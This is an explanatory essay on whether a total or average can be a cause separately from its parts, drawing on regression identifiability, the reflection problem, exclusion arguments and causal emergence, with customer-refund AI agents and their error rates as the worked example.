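An experimenter can cut the connections between agents without changing the agents themselves, so a sealed comparison could separate the effects of the agents' dispositions from the effects of their interaction in the July attack. She can't change an aggregate such as a team's average error rate separately from the team's members, because the members' error rates determine it. Algebra shows which attributions the evidence can still rule out.

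### One total, many attributions

Suppose the retailer runs two refunds agents, which pay X₁ and X₂ wrongful refunds in a week. The total is S = X₁ + X₂, and staff spend Y hours correcting the mistakes. To find out whether the hours depend on the individual agents or on the total, an analyst writes

Y = aX₁ + bX₂ + cS

Substituting X₁ + X₂ for S gives

Y = (a + c)X₁ + (b + c)X₂

Only the sums a + c and b + c affect the prediction. The analyst can therefore add any number k to both a and b, subtract it from c, and predict exactly the same hours:

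(a + k)X₁ + (b + k)X₂ + (c − k)S = aX₁ + bX₂ + cS

If every wrongful refund takes an hour to correct, we can predict the hours of work from the first agent's mistakes, the second agent's mistakes and their total. The coefficients (1, 1, 0) assign all the work to the agents, and (0, 0, 1) assign all of it to the total. In a week with three mistakes by one agent and four by the other, both predict seven hours, and so does (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). More weeks of records would not show which coefficients are right, because the total is always the sum of the two agents' mistakes.

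Experiments would not distinguish the two accounts either, as long as S remains the sum of the parts. If the engineers force the first agent to make five mistakes, both accounts predict nine hours. Telling them apart would require setting the total to nine while the agents' counts stayed at three and four, which is impossible.

The evidence does rule out some attributions. If the second agent's mistakes take two hours each, then a + c = 1 and b + c = 2, so a and b must differ and the total can't be all that matters. But (1, 2, 0), which uses only the agents' counts, still fits perfectly. Within this model, the data can never refute the claim that only the components matter. This is because the analyst defined S from the components, so it isn't evidence that wholes are unimportant.

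Statistical software may print a single answer anyway. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, mention ridge regression, which favours small coefficients and is commonly used when variables are perfectly correlated. When every mistake takes an hour, a ridge regression with a very light penalty gives coefficients of 1/3 for each agent's count and 2/3 for the total. If the analyst replaces the total with the average of the two counts, all three coefficients are 2/3, so the agents' coefficients double although the system is the same. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that it is more principled to run separate analyses, each leaving out any variable that its other variables determine.

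All this applies to the true total, not to a report of it. Suppose a monitoring tool reports the total to a payments agent, which slows down when the number is high. The reported number is then another component, and an engineer can measure its effect in the ordinary way, by changing it without changing either refunds agent's mistakes.

### When the parts nearly determine the whole

Some wrongful refunds might arise in handoffs between the agents, so that S = X₁ + X₂ + H, where H is the number of handoff errors. The coefficients now have a unique best estimate, but it may be very imprecise. Let R² be the share of the variance in S that X₁ and X₂ explain. Compared with a total that varied just as much but was unrelated to the agents' counts, the variance of the estimate of c grows by the variance inflation factor

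1 / (1 − R²)

If the components explain 98% of the variance in S, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, and the standard error is multiplied by √50, or about 7. Suppose 400 weeks of records would give a standard error of 0.1 without the correlation. With it, the standard error is 0.71, so an estimate of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 1.9. The retailer would need 20,000 weeks of records to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

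The errors in the three coefficients largely offset each other. If the estimate of c is too high by 0.7, the estimates of a and b will usually be too low by about the same amount. The regression can therefore predict next week's hours well and still be useless for attribution. Leaving out the agents' counts would shrink the standard error, but the coefficient on S would then absorb their effects.

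The estimate of c depends entirely on the 2% of variation in S that the components don't explain. c reflects the effect of handoffs only if that 2% comes from handoffs. If it comes from logging mistakes, a larger sample would only measure the effect of those mistakes more precisely. Deliberately varying the handoffs would be better. If this raised the unexplained share of the variance in S from 2% to 50%, the inflation factor would fall from 50 to 2.

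### The reflection problem

Economists and sociologists face a similar difficulty when they ask whether people in a group influence each other. Manski (1993) called it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. His *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. However many movements they watched, an observer who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour could not tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

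Suppose each agent in a large team has a prompt with some degree of leniency xᵢ, and approves doubtful refunds at a rate yᵢ. Its rate may depend on its own prompt, on the team's average prompt x̄ (if agents can read each other's instructions) and on the team's average approval rate ȳ (if they can see each other's decisions):

yᵢ = γxᵢ + δx̄ + βȳ

Averaging over the team gives ȳ = (γ + δ)x̄ / (1 − β), provided that β is not 1. Substituting this back gives

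yᵢ = γxᵢ + [(δ + βγ) / (1 − β)] x̄

The analyst wants both δ and β, but the data determine only γ and the number in square brackets. If γ = 1, agents that respond to each other's prompts (δ = 1, β = 0) and agents that respond to each other's decisions (δ = 0, β = 0.5) both follow yᵢ = xᵢ + x̄. The analyst could tell from the records that the team influences its members, but not whether they respond to each other's prompts or decisions.

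Changing the prompts would not show whether agents respond to each other's decisions or only to their prompts, because both explanations predict the same approval rates for every set of prompts. But an engineer can change the average decision without changing the average prompt, because the two are distinct, unlike a total and its parts. Suppose she forces half the agents to approve 20 percentage points more often and leaves every prompt unchanged. The other half will approve about 7 points more often if agents respond to each other's decisions, but their approval rate won't change if they respond only to prompts.

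Manski's 1991 working paper adds that a researcher who doesn't know in advance which group each person responds to can't infer that group from people's behaviour. Engineers have an advantage here because the scaffold controls which agents see which messages. Cohen-Cole (2004) shows that the collinearity can also disappear when people respond to several groups instead of one.

Sociologists call the effect of a group's characteristics on its members a contextual effect. Multilevel models, which analyse individuals and their groups together, estimate it by subtracting the slope within groups from the slope between groups. Suppose an agent whose prompt is one unit more lenient than its teammates' approves 0.2 more refunds per ticket, and a team whose average prompt is one unit more lenient approves 0.5 more per ticket. The contextual effect is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It may reflect influence between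 agents, or something else that the more lenient teams have in common.

This calculation requires agents in the same team to differ. If every agent in a team has the same prompt, xᵢ always equals x̄, and the data determine only the sum, 0.5. An engineer who gives a new prompt to every agent at once has the same problem, and would need some mixed teams to find out how much of the change comes from each agent's own prompt.

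### Interventions with more than one target

Philosophers have studied what it means to intervene on a whole when its behaviour consists of what its parts do. On Carl Craver's mutual manipulability account, a part's behaviour is relevant to the behaviour of the whole if changing either one changes the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Blocking potassium channels in certain cells should affect the folding, and touching the plant makes those cells release potassium, so on Craver's account the release is relevant to the folding.

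An attention head can pass in the same way. Ablating it changes the model's answer, and asking a different question changes both the answer and the head's output.

But touching the plant acts on the cells directly, not through the folding, which consists of what the cells do. Baumgartner and Gebharter call an intervention fat-handed if it influences its effect along two or more causal paths. They show that this is a problem for Craver's account, which relies on James Woodward's 2003 definition of an intervention. Under that definition, an intervention on the whole must affect the parts only through the whole. But every change in the whole involves a change in some part, and if the relation between them isn't causal, the intervention must have reached that part by a separate path. Craver's test would then imply that no part is ever relevant to its whole.

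Bert Leuridan avoids this conclusion by accepting that wholes and parts cause each other. Most philosophers in this debate reject such mutual causation, partly because it would require instantaneous causal loops. In 2011 Woodward revised his definition to allow separate paths that run through the properties on which the whole supervenes. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that wholes and parts then count as causes of each other again, which contradicts the view that their relation isn't causal. Their own solution adds the condition that X causes Y only if it is possible to change X strictly before Y changes. The folding overlaps in time with the changes in the cells, so neither causes the other.

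This makes the theory consistent but leaves a problem with the evidence. If every intervention on the whole also affects a part directly, the two will change together whether the part helps make up the whole or the intervention has two separate effects. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest continuing to look for new ways to change the whole. If every one also changes some part from the proposed set, the best explanation is that those parts make up the whole. The conclusion could still be wrong, because someone might later find an intervention that changes the whole alone.

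Engineers often don't need this inference, because they wrote the formula for the total. It is more useful inside a model, where nobody designed the relation between an attention head's output and a behaviour. However, Baumgartner and Gebharter assume that the experimenter has cancelled out any compensating responses, and self-repair makes this hard in language models.

### One change of the whole, several changes of the parts

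An instruction to change the whole can also be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who recommend lowering total cholesterol because they find that a high level is associated with heart disease. They don't know that the total combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it.

In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of the two is high.

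| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease, first version | Risk, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first version, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on how the intervention changes the two kinds of cholesterol. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the risk is 61%, because most of them have high LDL. That figure doesn't predict the result of either intervention. A randomised trial would not reveal the problem, since it would produce a single result that depended on how its drug or diet changed each kind. Spirtes and Scheines prefer to report both possible results, or to say that the effect is indeterminate.

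In the second version, medium total cholesterol gives a 30% risk of heart disease whether HDL is high or low, so its effect on heart disease is well defined. But another disease in the example affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so the risk of that disease at medium total cholesterol still depends on how much of the total is HDL. The same aggregate can therefore have a definite effect on one outcome but not on another.

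Similarly, a retailer that aims to cut its average error rate could do so by handling either easy tickets or hard ones better, and the two might have very different effects on complaints.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that when a physical cause is sufficient for an effect, a higher-level property that depends on that cause contributes nothing to the effect. He was arguing against the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. According to *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023), the argument is supposed to show that anyone who holds this view must accept that mental properties, and higher-level properties in general, have no effects.

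List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, state the exclusion principle behind this argument. If a property F supervenes on a physical property F*, and F* is causally sufficient for G, then F can't cause G. In the retailer's case, the agents' counts of three and four are sufficient for the seven hours of work, so the total of seven would have no effect. The same reasoning applies to the counts, because they depend on what happened in each run, which depends on the model's activations and ultimately on the computer chips. Unless there is a reason to stop the argument at some level, it also implies that no prompt or agent ever causes anything.

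In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), Woodward replies that exclusion arguments rely on holding the wrong things fixed. Holding customers' disputes fixed was a fair test of the policy handbook because the agent could still consult it or not, but holding both agents' counts fixed is not a fair test of the total, because the total then cannot vary. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he argues that an intervention on a higher-level property should also change whatever realises it, and that the realiser is not a confounder.

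But Woodward doesn't accept every aggregate as a cause. *Downward Causation and Levels* requires the effect to be the same, or almost the same, whichever lower-level state realises the higher-level value. Many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, for example, and the differences between them hardly affect its pressure. Total cholesterol fails this condition in the first version of the heart disease example and meets it in the second.

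*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) rejects the relaxed definition of an intervention. It would count a higher level as a cause only if that level could change first and then affect the lower level through a separate mechanism, such as feedback control. The retailer's total doesn't meet this condition. A controller that set a target for the total and adjusted the agents to reach it would come closer, but an engineer would call the controller another component.

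List and Menzies instead hold that a cause must make a difference to its effect. The effect must occur when the cause is present and not occur when it is absent, which they test in the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Suppose an alarm sounds when the two agents make at least five mistakes between them, and one makes three and the other four. If the total had been below five, the alarm would have been silent. If the counts had been slightly different, say three and five, it would still have sounded. The total reaching five therefore made the difference, not the exact pair of counts.

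Suppose instead that the alarm sounds only when the first agent makes three mistakes, so the total makes no difference of its own. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is true in some cases and false in others, so whether a lower-level cause excludes a higher-level one depends on the system. It also depends on which alternatives count as most similar, which can be controversial in less tidy examples.

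Higher-level causes are compatible with a complete lower-level explanation. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, endorses List and Menzies' argument but rejects the common view that a property that can be realised in many ways can't be reduced to lower-level ones. His example is being locked, which padlocks and combination locks achieve in different ways. We can explain each lock mechanically and still say that the door stayed shut because it was locked.

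*Anti-reductionist Interventionism* responds to Alexander Gebharter's argument that causal Bayesian networks, the graphs on which modern interventionism relies, vindicate Kim. They might seem to because, once a network contains both agents' counts, adding their total can't improve any prediction. That already followed from the equation for Y, but the two sides disagree about whether a cause must add predictive information beyond the properties that determine it.

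### Causal emergence

In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues argued that a higher-level description of a system can sometimes contain more causal information than the detailed one, which they call causal emergence. They measure this with effective information, the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when an experimenter sets the system to each possible present state equally often.

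Suppose a ticket is with agent A, B or C, or is closed. At each step, an open ticket goes to one of the three agents at random, possibly the same one, and a closed ticket stays closed. If the experimenter sets all four states equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty for an open ticket and none for a closed one. The effective information is therefore

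2 − 0.75 × 1.585 = 0.81 bits

The ticket can also be described only as open or closed. Each state always leads to itself, so setting the ticket to each state equally often gives 1 bit of effective information. That is 0.19 bits more than the detailed description gives, so on Hoel's account the simpler description has the stronger causal structure.

Critics reply that the gain comes from the choice of interventions. The experimenter opened the ticket 75% of the time in the detailed description but 50% of the time in the simpler one. If she opens it 75% of the time in both, the simpler description also has 0.81 bits. If she opens it 50% of the time in both, dividing those cases equally among the agents in the detailed description, both descriptions have 1 bit.

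For any given set of interventions, a summary of the states can't carry more information than the states themselves. Setting each state equally often is neutral only relative to a list of states, and the two descriptions use different lists. This undermines a possible defence of the method, that it is a neutral way to test any description, whatever happens in normal use.

In this example the simpler description is still a good one, because which agent has a ticket doesn't affect whether it closes. Woodward requires this of a higher-level cause, and it holds without any extra bits of information. Ohmura and colleagues also object that work on causal emergence doesn't define a higher-level cause that someone could intervene on independently.

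### Breaking the tie

The tie between parts and whole breaks if an experimenter can change something other than the component properties that determine the aggregate. Suppose three copies of an agent judge whether a refund is allowed, and the system follows the majority. Judging alone, each copy is wrong on 20% of tickets, independently of the others. In one communication pattern, the copies judge separately, so the system is wrong when at least two of them are:

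3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

In the other pattern, the first copy shares its answer and the other two adopt it, so the system is wrong whenever the first copy is. The table compares the two patterns and shows what happens if the retailer replaces all three copies with a better agent.

| Error rate of each copy when alone | Copies judge separately | Copies see the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 20% |
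| 10% | 2.8% | 10% |

Within each row, the members are the same and only the organisation differs, which changes the system's error rate by 9.6 points for the original agent and 7.2 for the better one. Down each column, replacing the original agent with the better one changes the error rate by 7.6 points when the copies judge separately and 10 when they see the first answer. The copies' average error rate when alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two patterns.

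The 9.6-point loss comes from an interaction between a component and the organisation. Each copy tends to adopt any answer it sees, and the copies can see each other's answers. The tendency alone doesn't explain the loss, because it does no harm when the copies judge separately. An engineer could remove the loss either by changing the prompt so that the copies ignore each other's answers or by hiding the answers.

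The figures also depend on the copies making mistakes independently. If they were always wrong on the same tickets, the error rate would be 20% under both patterns. Copies of one model may well share many of their mistakes.

Another test varies how the components produce the same aggregate. The table shows three teams whose average error rate is 20%. It also includes a third design, in which the scaffold sends each ticket to one randomly chosen agent.

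| Error rates of the three agents | One agent chosen at random | Separate judgements, majority wins | Others adopt the first agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 0%, 0%, 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

When the scaffold chooses an agent at random, the rate of wrongful refunds depends only on the agents' average error rate. The retailer can treat that average as a cause of wrongful refunds and predict the effect of lowering it without knowing which agent will improve. In the other two designs, the average has no single effect, so "Reduce the average error rate to 15%" would be an ambiguous instruction, as with total cholesterol. For example, if the second and third agents always adopt the first agent's answer, improving either of them would achieve nothing.

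So whether an average is a useful cause depends on how the agents are organised, and experiments can test this. Under random assignment, though, experiments can't determine whether the average error rate or the three agents' individual rates produced the wrongful refunds, because both descriptions predict the same result for every change anyone could make to the agents. The choice between them depends on what the retailer needs. The average is enough to forecast the number of wrongful refunds, but an engineer who wants to lower the average has to know which agents to repair.
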